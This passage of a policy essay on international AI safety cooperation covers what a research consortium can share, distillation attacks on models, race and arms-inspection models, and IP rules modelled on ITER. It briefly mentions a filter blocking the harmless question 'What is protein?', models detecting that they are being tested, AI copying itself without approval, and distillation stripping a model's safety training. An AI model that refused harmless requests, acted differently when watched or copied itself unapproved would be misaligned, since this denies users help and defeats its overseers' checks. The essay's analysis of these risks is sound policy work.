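An assessment panel reviews existing research but does not produce the research that is missing. The IPCC can rely on decades of work by public institutes with their own satellites and weather stations. In AI, the companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and decide what to publish. A panel could report that nobody knows how safely agents behave in Telugu, but someone else would have to write the tasks, translate the tools and grade the answers. The Network can do work on that scale. Neither the panel nor the Network has the money for larger experiments, such as training many models that differ only in their data. Those experiments are the best reason to build a laboratory. A panel might be better than a CERN for AI at getting governments to agree on the facts, but it does not replace a laboratory that can run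 such experiments.

### Rules and inspection before research

Others think governments should introduce binding rules, with inspectors to enforce them, before organising research. In their view, companies already know enough to be more careful but lack a reason to be. They expect that a joint laboratory would give governments something to announce while the companies carried on as before.

Støre said the institution he and Stubb want would be comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thinks even that would take too long, because a worldwide agreement would need years of negotiation. The EU and the American government could act now, he said, by enforcing European law and existing laws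 against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He expects the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, to end reckless behaviour quickly.

Spielkamp's objection to slow negotiations applies at least as much to a joint laboratory, but it is weaker against the Network. Neither a network nor a laboratory can by itself force a developer to give access to its models, but legal enforcement could. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. An institute backed by that power does not have to rely on the developer's goodwill. But the power reaches only developers that do business in the EU, and a government outside the EU would need its own law and a market large enough that developers would not simply leave.

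Inspectors also need to know what to look for. The nuclear agency's inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and physicists agree on how much a bomb requires. An AI inspector would have to decide whether a model's behaviour in a test shows that it is dangerous. In the Network's third exercise, the automated judges often disagreed with the human graders, who sometimes disagreed with one another. If inspectors approved models based on such tests, they might reassure the public about a model that nobody had properly examined.

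Even without better tests, governments could now require companies to report serious incidents and let qualified evaluators examine models before release. Neither rule depends on researchers agreeing on how to score the results. Governments could leave legal limits on a model's capabilities until researchers can measure those capabilities reliably.

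## What can be shared without leaking secrets or dangerous capabilities

Members of any consortium, even one limited to close allies, have to decide what they can safely share with one another. Protected information leaks when someone not entitled to it obtains it through theft, carelessness or inference from what members legitimately shared. A leak often harms someone other than the careless party, so a member with few secrets of its own may guard other people's badly.

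### What can leak and who suffers

Leaked weights do the most damage, because nobody can recall a copy and whoever has it can train away the safeguards. If someone copies company X's weights, X loses what it spent on training and state A loses part of its lead. If criminals get the model, they may harm people in any country.

A leaked training method does damage more slowly, because a rival still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. But a researcher can carry it home in her head, as Klaus Fuchs did with details of the atomic bomb's design. X and A bear most of the loss. Some trade secrets matter only commercially, such as a release date or the price of a training data licence. If these leak, X loses and its competitor Y gains, so a consortium would have secrets to protect even if all its members came from A.

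Sharing methods for drawing out dangerous abilities can make existing models more dangerous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the harmless example of telling language models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their performance on many tasks. If a tester found an equally simple instruction that made a model better at planning cyberattacks, anyone who read it could use it the same day.

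Test results can be sensitive even when they contain no technique. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could steer competitors or criminals towards research they had not thought promising. If E's developers read that X's next model is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in factory software, they learn that this is possible. The leak harms X and A first, and perhaps the factories later.

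Partners may also learn about one another's weaknesses. Researchers who want to know whether a model could shut down C's power grid need to know how C defends it. C has the most to lose from such a project, even if it has no advanced AI of its own. AI companies face a similar danger, since a detailed report of a break-in shows other thieves where to try.

### What rivals could study together

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety research geopolitical rivals could share, with the United States and China as their main case. They considered four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might also expose secrets about other strategic technologies, or give a participant the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

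They judged each risk for four areas of research:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
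| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim. If E declares that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing power, A needs to confirm the figure but not to learn how E trained the model. The two governments can agree beforehand on what an inspection will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals also have a reason to develop verification methods together, because each is more likely to trust a method it helped build.

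Some risk remains. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may notice how its owner protects it. A participant could also hide a flaw in the checking system and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to judge a company's safety policy, or general standards for protecting weights, without describing any company's actual defences. The risk is low because the parties write down what they all already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

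Some infrastructure is safer to share than others. Sharing testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, reveals little sensitive information. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier because someone could use it to build a harmful system, although other users might notice. The risk also varies among evaluations. Tests for biological or cyber capabilities require specialist knowledge that governments guard. Rivals could more safely work together to test how often a model produces false or biased statements, or to study why test scores are unreliable.

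These ratings are judgements based on historical examples, earlier research and basic game theory, not on measurements of how much information leaked from real projects. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, and their method favours subjects on which the parties have least to teach one another. For example, a standard that records common knowledge is safe to negotiate, but it would not help researchers learn why a model deceives its users. They also gave no separate rating to interpretability or to the training experiments for which a joint laboratory would be most useful.

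### What the British and American institutes could pass on

Thurnherr, who also contributed to the study of rivals, considered what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with the rest of the International Network. For each kind of information, an institute would ask whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, and whether the information might belong to a company. If the answer to both questions was clearly no, it would share the information. If either answer was clearly yes, it would withhold the information, except perhaps from a trusted ally. It would decide unclear cases individually.

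| With whom | Information |
|---|---|
| The whole Network, by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of incidents |
| The Network, case by case | Unfinished research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, test results for released models |
| At most, selected allies | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results for unreleased models, access to those models, weights and other company secrets |

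A test result can become less sensitive with time. Thurnherr would withhold pre-release test results from the Network until the company had released the model, and then consider sharing them case by case.

Apart from security, her main concern is that companies might stop trusting the institutes. Suppose X lets A's institute test a new model, the institute sends the results to nine others, and one of those leaks them. X may then refuse to share more unless the law requires it. The institute might not know what to ask for, since it depends on X to learn what exists. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the same trade-off: a network can spare companies from dealing with each institute separately, but it also creates more places where their secrets can leak.

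This is a good argument for an institute that relies on goodwill. Thurnherr acknowledges that it weakens if governments can compel companies to share information, as the European Commission now can for evaluations under the AI Act. Under her proposal, the other members would also receive only standards and software, and would learn about a dangerous model only after its release. Britain's institute was in a similar position in September 2026, after it lost access to unreleased models.

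Secrecy is hardest to justify for cyber incidents, because the same attack may work on several companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks better sharing of information and incidents second in importance on its agenda. It suggests adapting the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers through which companies in other industries warn one another of attacks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already cited these centres and asked how to decide who was trustworthy enough to join. A consortium could reconcile such sharing with Thurnherr's caution by describing the method of attack to all members and leaving out the victim's name and the layout of its systems.

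### Protective measures and what they cost

Graded clearance limits each researcher to the information her background check allows. It stops colleagues from discussing their work freely and, as Belfield expects of strict security, makes recruitment harder. It also fails if the checks are poor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in September 2026 that about 50,000 contractors had used models without the usual filters. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so reviewers could not easily find suspicious conversations later. A consortium should therefore vet researchers itself or audit whoever does, and keep records of everything researchers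 do with safeguards off.

Work in secure rooms, without phones or an internet connection, is slow. Researchers lose time travelling and often cannot use their normal software, and colleagues elsewhere find it harder to repeat their experiments.

If researchers test a model on the owner's premises, its weights never leave the building, but the owner controls how long they can work and what they see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that restricted access and lack of time make evaluations less rigorous, and that wider access can help evaluators miss fewer dangers. The owner may also see the test questions and train its next model to answer them. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which neither side can read the other's data, might prevent this. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials that suggest such environments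 can keep test data private.

Users can copy a model's behavior even through query-only, or black-box, access, which looks like the safest arrangement. A user who collects enough of the model's answers can train a second model to produce similar ones, a technique called distillation. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), attackers need only this access to approximate a model or partly reconstruct it. In one case, researchers recovered some of the weights of commercial language models.

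Copying one skill from an AI model well enough to be useful may take few questions. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to further train an Alibaba model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of far larger efforts, totaling more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

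How much this helped the Chinese developers is disputed. An American official told Reuters (via The Straits Times) that distillation on this scale was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it only one factor. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the smallest campaign, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, as negligible. Newer accusations about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rest largely on anonymous sources and company statements, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted. A distilled copy cannot do everything a leading model can, and it may be less safe than the original. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that a medical model's safety training collapsed in a copy, even though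 the questions used to make the copy were harmless.

Companies have responded by restricting what users can see. Anthropic focused on Claude's reasoning, the text Claude writes before answering, which the company considers the most valuable material for imitators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic said in October that, by its own evaluations, its measures had cut the data taken by 90% to 99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reported that the company did not know how long they would keep working. Some legitimate users had to change their software, and Anthropic now charges for certain blocked requests.

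Hiding a model's reasoning would hurt safety researchers more than most users, because that text is some of their best evidence of whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Ordinary filters also interfere with their work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. If a biologist tested the model through the same filters, the results would reflect the filters more than the model.

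A consortium can guard against copying better than a public service can because it knows who its users are. The International Network's third joint exercise needed only about 1,400 test runs for each model. X could show approved researchers the full reasoning, limit each project to a few times that many questions, and check the records for attempts at copying. This would prevent anything like the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax, but not a project like the one in Shanghai, which needed only about 5,000 answers. X would therefore still have to trust the people it admitted.

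Delaying publication gives a company time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Meanwhile, others facing the same danger don't know about it, and researchers elsewhere may waste months on a problem someone has already solved. A fixed maximum delay would stop the company from postponing publication indefinitely.

Members can also review a paper before release and remove dangerous details. Readers then have to take some findings on trust, because they cannot repeat an experiment whose method is missing. If X does the reviewing, it may also remove details that are merely embarrassing. To avoid this, the consortium could let X propose cuts and have an independent panel approve only those that remove dangerous details or protect genuine trade secrets.

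### Six outputs in the invented example

Suppose researchers from A and B study X's unreleased model, and one project tests whether it could break into the control systems of B's waterworks. E, the rival state, takes part as an observer. The members could divide six of the consortium's outputs like this:

| Output | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of how often models invent facts | All of it | All of it | All of it |
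| Method for checking how much computing power a training run used | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| Results of the waterworks test | Full results at once | Full results at once | A warning at once, a summary after the model's release |
| Technique that drew out the model's hacking skill | Named testers only | Named testers only | Nothing |
| Survey of weaknesses in B's waterworks | Only what its testers need | All of it | Nothing |
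| Weights of X's model | Approved researchers, on X's machines | Approved researchers, on X's machines | Nothing |

The benchmark and the checking method are easy to share because neither improves a weapon. The researchers should still keep some benchmark questions secret from every developer, including X, so that nobody can train a model to pass.

The test results are harder to share safely. If E's waterworks use the same equipment as B's, silence would leave millions of people in E exposed. But if the members told E that X's model can attack such equipment, E's armed forces would learn what to build. The news might also make E race harder, an effect that economists have modelled. The members could instead name the faulty part and recommend a repair, without mentioning the model. E's engineers might guess how the members found the flaw, but they would learn little about how to exploit it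 with AI.

B receives the results before release, although Thurnherr would not send them to the whole Network. Her exception for trusted allies covers B because it is a member bound by the consortium's security rules and its own waterworks are at risk.

A owns most of the technology but should not see everything. B could build a simulated waterworks with the same equipment but a different layout, so that A's testers would learn little about the real one. The test would be less realistic, but B might accept that.

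X keeps the weights in every case. A's government does not need a copy for safety research, and B's researchers can study the model's inner workings without taking a copy away. E's researchers could do similar work on open models.

### Research that improves both safety and performance

Critics may object that this division is artificial, because much safety research also makes AI systems more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to teach it to give better ones. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety improvement that also improves performance. Thurnherr doubts that researchers can always separate work on safety from work on capabilities.

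Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it added safeguards to limit Claude's help with developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* called the border between such development and other AI research, including much safety research, "extremely blurry". A filter based on that border will probably block some people it should help.

The critics are right that no clean line exists, but a consortium can manage without one. It has to judge how much each result would help each recipient. A better way to make models follow instructions would improve any model, while a method for counting chips wouldn't help anyone build a better one. How much a result helps also depends on what the recipient already knows. If E's researchers would probably find a method within a few months, A gains little by hiding it.

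The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A method that reliably stopped an AI system from copying itself without human approval might also be suitable for sharing, if researchers could explain it without revealing how they had trained the system.

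Reliability research is a harder case. If E's generals have held back an AI weapon because it sometimes attacks the wrong target, a method that fixes the fault would let them use it, while a test that exposes the fault would give them a reason to keep waiting. A therefore risks less by sharing the test than the fix, although E's engineers could also use the test to measure progress towards their own fix.

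## What formal models say about leakage and cooperation

Whether sharing research helps or harms depends on how others react, which economists and political scientists have modeled formally. These models simplify so much that their numbers are only illustrations, but they are useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

### When firms do more research together

Suppose two competing firms can decide separately or together how much research to do. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) showed that which arrangement leads to more research depends on the spillover, the share of the benefit from one firm's research that the other gets without paying.

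In their model, each firm first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its cost of making a product. The firms then compete by choosing how much to produce. One firm's research gives its rival some free knowledge but also makes the first firm a stronger competitor. The rival gains overall if more than half of the research's benefit spills over, and loses if less than half does.

Firms that choose their research together, to maximise their combined profit, take into account this effect on each other, which a firm deciding alone ignores. They therefore do less research than separate firms when the spillover is below one half, and more when it is above.

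In symbols, the price is a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold. A unit initially costs c to make (A in the original). If the firms do research x₁ and x₂, firm 1's unit cost falls to c − x₁ − βx₂, where β is the spillover. Its research costs γx₁²/2, so each further unit of research costs more than the last. Firm 1 then produces:

q₁ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The factor 2β − 1 measures how the rival's research affects firm 1, and it changes from negative to positive at β = ½. Firm 1's profit is bq₁² − γx₁²/2. Maximising each firm's profit separately, or the two profits together, gives the research per firm:

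- Separate choice: x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- Joint choice: x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

With a = 20, c = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, the results are:

| Spillover β | Choice of research | Research per firm | Fall in unit cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separate | 2.63 | 3.16 | 11.23 |
| 0.2 | Joint | 1.59 | 1.90 | 12.06 |
| 0.8 | Separate | 1.75 | 3.16 | 11.23 |
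| 0.8 | Joint | 3.13 | 5.63 | 9.58 |
| 1 | Separate | 1.43 | 2.86 | 11.43 |
| 1 | Joint | 4.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

A consortium can raise β among its members. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that spillovers are higher among members than between independent firms, and that β reaches 1 if members communicate perfectly, for example in integrated laboratories.

However, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that partners who share their results but choose their research separately make less technical progress and charge higher prices than independent firms, because each leaves the work to the other. Likewise, in the table, the fall in unit cost shrinks from 3.16 to 2.86 when separate firms go from sharing 20% to sharing everything. Consumers did best when partners also chose their research jointly. A charter that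 only obliges members to share findings could therefore reduce how much research they do, at least where it has commercial value. This is an argument for a common budget, which the International Network lacks.

Unequal access is a further problem. Suppose company X in state A works with a similar company in state B, but A's export rules let less information out than B's. X receives 80% of the benefit of its partner's research, while the partner receives 20% of the benefit of X's. With the other numbers unchanged, X does 3.36 units of research and earns 20.1, while its partner does 1.27 units and earns 8.4. If each received 20%, each would earn 12.3, so B's company would do better if both shared little than if it accepted one-sided terms. X earns more from the one-sided terms than from equal sharing at 80%, which would earn each company 16.2, so B cannot expect X to offer equal access.

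Joint research can also lead to cooperation that harms customers. At β = 0.8, firms that coordinate production as well as research do more research, 3.78 units each, but sell 8.4 units of the product instead of 10.4. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) finds that splitting one joint venture into two competing ones can lower prices. This weakly supports having both an allied consortium and one of mid-sized states, since low prices are a poor measure of safety.

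### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

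Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth almost s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can remove the incentive to overtake by choosing s = Δ/e, which makes the two values equal, or s = 1 if the lead is larger than e. As the lead shrinks below e, the leader has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

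If each team knows only its own capability, it sets s at that capability divided by 1 + e. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose μ/2e. In each case 1 is the maximum. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
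| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When μ = 2, learning the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and it can then win only if its rival is weak too. Teams that know both capabilities take large risks whenever the race is close, even if both are strong, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. In the third row, the extra knowledge makes the race safer, because a leader that knows it is far ahead takes no risk, while a team that knows only its own capability always takes some.

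Suppose teams A and E are racing, with e = 1 and μ = 2, and A has a capability of 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, A sets its level of precautions, s, at 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk. If both learn that E's capability is 0.4, A takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero. If they learn that it is 1.5, A cuts s to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. A consortium's test results could therefore make the race safer or much more dangerous, depending on the capability gap they reveal. In practice, one state would probably learn more than the other, a case that Armstrong and colleagues did not model.

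The risk also depends on the number of teams. At e = 1 and μ = 2, a third team raises the risks in the table's second row to 33%, 50% and 53%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams. If B, C and D trained their own frontier model, they would add a team. The formulas exaggerate the danger of this, though, because they treat an ally as being as hostile as E.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck also matters. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))], where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

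With e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing both states' capabilities was safer than knowing only one's own when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a race that depends heavily on luck, a state gains little by cutting corners, even if its rival is close. At the same values of e and μ, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not states know their rivals' capabilities, so the extra knowledge does almost no harm even there. The warning against revealing capabilities is therefore much less general than the earlier paper suggests.

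Emery-Xu and colleagues also use historical races to illustrate their model, though these cases do not test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without offering proof. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented this build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik publicly proved Soviet progress and made the Americans speed up their own satellite programme.

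Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end. They concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, so a consortium would have to guess whether openness or secrecy is safer for frontier AI.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also use its knowledge to persuade a rival not to race. In *The IAEA Solution* by Stafford and Trager (2022), the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of one kind of research. Cash payments would work less well, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. The bargain can work even if the two sides cannot check each other perfectly.

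When the rewards for winning are high, sharing knowledge with a laggard in exchange for its restraint works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind poses no threat, while one that has almost caught up has less reason to stop. A therefore has a reason to share knowledge with E in exchange for restraint, but less reason to share it with its allies B, C and D, which could not race alone. These allies might improve their bargaining position by pooling their resources, even if they never trained a frontier model.

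Sharing can also speed up a race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives the probability that a system is safe as 1 − exp(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research before release and λ is the speed at which that research progresses. If λ is 0.5 a year, two years of research give a 63% chance of safety and one year gives 39%. If cooperation leads the partners to release earlier, everyone bears the added risk. The paper concludes that cooperation then increases the total expected damage unless the partners pay a fee that reflects that damage. It also points out that rivals must negotiate a contract without disclosing sensitive information, so leakage is a risk even before anyone joins.

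*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about restraint. It argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, and races only if it expects a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper bases this on the claim that an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for would also bring the greatest risk of war and loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

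Both arguments require governments to fear the technology at least as much as they fear each other. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe (e = 1 in the race model) has much less reason to hold back. If governments face a trust dilemma, being able to check on each other is very valuable.

### When checking an agreement reveals too much

Inspections that check whether a state is keeping an arms agreement can also expose its military weaknesses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that could secretly arm and another that wants to inspect it. The inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but the more they see, the better their own state would do in a conflict. If they would learn too much, their state would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement, so the host refuses to let them in.

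In symbols, τ is the chance of detecting a secret weapons programme in one period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. States value the next period at δ times the present one. S is what the two states together save by avoiding a conflict. N is what the host could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon, and P is what it could expect after being caught. The host will not cheat if:

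δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The left side is the most the host can lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Better inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive.

The second condition limits W, what the inspecting state could expect from a conflict given what its inspectors have seen. V is what the host could expect if it expelled the inspectors and its programme then failed:

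1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value of what the states are arguing over. If their best alternatives to the agreement are together worth more than that, at least one state will break it.

Suppose δ = 0.9, so the total is 10. In a conflict now, the inspecting state would get 7, the host would get 2, and the fighting would destroy 1. With the new weapon the host would get 8. The programme costs 0.1 per period and has a 10% chance of success. The second condition then limits W to about 7.5. Without inspections, the inspecting state has a 20% chance of detecting cheating, too low for an agreement. Inspections raise that chance, but every ten percentage points also move some of the host's expected share of a conflict to the inspecting state:

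| Amount moved per ten points | Lowest detection chance that deters cheating | Highest detection chance the host can safely allow | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 71% | Possible |
| 0.3 | 55% | 37% | Impossible |

Inspectors can sometimes learn less without becoming less effective. In negotiations over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two governments settled on more limited inspections. For these, the Americans had devised a sensor that identified banned missiles leaving a production site without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Between the world wars, by contrast, Britain refused inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were.

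In the invented example, A and E might agree to limit their largest training runs. Although A is stronger, it has more to fear from inspections, because X's most valuable methods are in the same data centres as the chips that inspectors would want to count. A device that recorded how long the chips ran, but not what they calculated, could serve the same purpose as the missile sensor.

B, C and D face a similar problem inside their consortium. They would notice at once if X closed their accounts. But they would have to examine X's computers to find out whether it was hiding a stronger model, and A would have good reason to refuse.

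Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to resist spies. The United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected Iraq's weapons, and Iraq feared that inspections would help the Americans overthrow its government. D could offer to monitor A and E, but as A's ally it would struggle to win E's trust.

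### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each player as a single decision-maker, but A consists of a government and two companies with different interests. X may want to publish an impressive test result while A's government wants to hide it, or X may conceal a problem from the government. A's government could sign an agreement in good faith and later find that X had broken it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, acknowledges that it omits companies and smaller states. It also assumes that its two players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, although joint research is supposed to raise that rate.

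None of the three main models includes a safety finding that helps everyone without reducing performance. Adding one to *Racing to the Precipice* can increase the risk. Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, e = 0.5, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader chooses s = 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk. If both teams then receive a finding that makes one AI in five safe regardless of other precautions, skipping precautions becomes less dangerous, so the laggard is more tempted to overtake. The leader has to cut s to 0.35 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 52%. A finding that worked half the time would instead lower the risk to 35%. Small improvements may therefore need an agreement that stops competitors from using them to go faster.

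The basic race model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, each state invested less in safety because its own precautions protected it less. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, e = 0.9, and neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities, the states choose 45% less safety than in the basic model, unless they choose full safety in both models. This strengthens the case for including E in some safety research.

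The simplest models also ignore some differences between players. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does distinguish a leader from a laggard, and finds that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. But the consortium has four unequal members and an outside rival, E, and member A wants to inform member B without informing E.

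The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 5% chance of leaking a secret, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks it is 14% with three recipients and 40% with ten. Real recipients are not independent, since one spy agency might attack them all or several might use the same faulty software. Before giving a secret to another member, the consortium would need to judge whether that member's research was worth the added risk, and none of these models estimates the value of that research.

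## Who owns the results and what part companies play

A company will hesitate to bring a model into a consortium if it might lose control of the model, and a government will hesitate to pay for research that its own institutes might later have to buy. Joint programmes usually address both worries by separating background intellectual property, which a participant owned before joining or developed outside the project, from generated intellectual property, which the joint work produces.

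### How ITER divides inventions

The fusion project ITER is a useful model because its members include rivals: China, Russia, the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Under an annex to their 2006 agreement, a member owns any invention it makes while working for the project, and the central organisation owns any invention made by people who work for it. A clause in the American *Contract No. DE-AC02-09CH11466* (Law Insider, 2019) applies the second rule even to people on loan from a company.

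The other members' rights to use the invention depend on their purpose. For publicly funded fusion research, they receive a non-exclusive, irrevocable, royalty-free licence, according to ITER. For commercial fusion, such as building a power plant, the owner must still offer them a licence but may charge for it, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. For uses outside fusion, such as a magnet for a hospital scanner, the annex only encourages the owner to reach a deal.

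Background property stays with its owner. But a member that builds its own patented technology into a part for ITER must license that technology for the same public research, because the other members could not otherwise use what they had paid for. The duty is weaker for trade secrets, which the owner must try to make available but may charge for. ITER (2013) explained to potential suppliers that members must identify the background property they use and declare the property they generate. Members also pass the duties on to their contractors. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that provides Europe's share of ITER, can require a contractor to license its background technology to another firm that needs it, on fair and reasonable conditions.

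The annex published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006) keeps the licences in force after a member withdraws. A departing country therefore can't stop the other members from using its inventions, and it keeps the right to use theirs.

An AI consortium could copy most of this, but model weights would be harder to handle. Suppose researchers take company X's model and train it to flag uncertain answers. The original weights are X's background property and the training method is generated property, but the new weights combine the two. If the other members could claim a free research licence to the new weights, as ITER's members can for patented technology built into a part, they would get nearly everything in the original weights, and X would not agree to that. The charter could instead assign the new weights to X and the method to the researchers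 who devised it. In return, X should keep the altered model available on its own machines long enough for others to repeat the experiment.

### Why safety findings might be freer than inventions

A company loses money when a rival uses its fusion patent for free. It may gain when a rival uses its AI safety method, because an accident with the rival's model could bring public anger and strict new rules on both companies. The citizens of every member state are also safer if both companies use the method. In 1959, Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt for free. A licence fee would have raised some money but left some cars without the belt.

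Open findings are also easier to check. If only paying members can use a method for detecting deception, few people will try it on models its inventors never considered.

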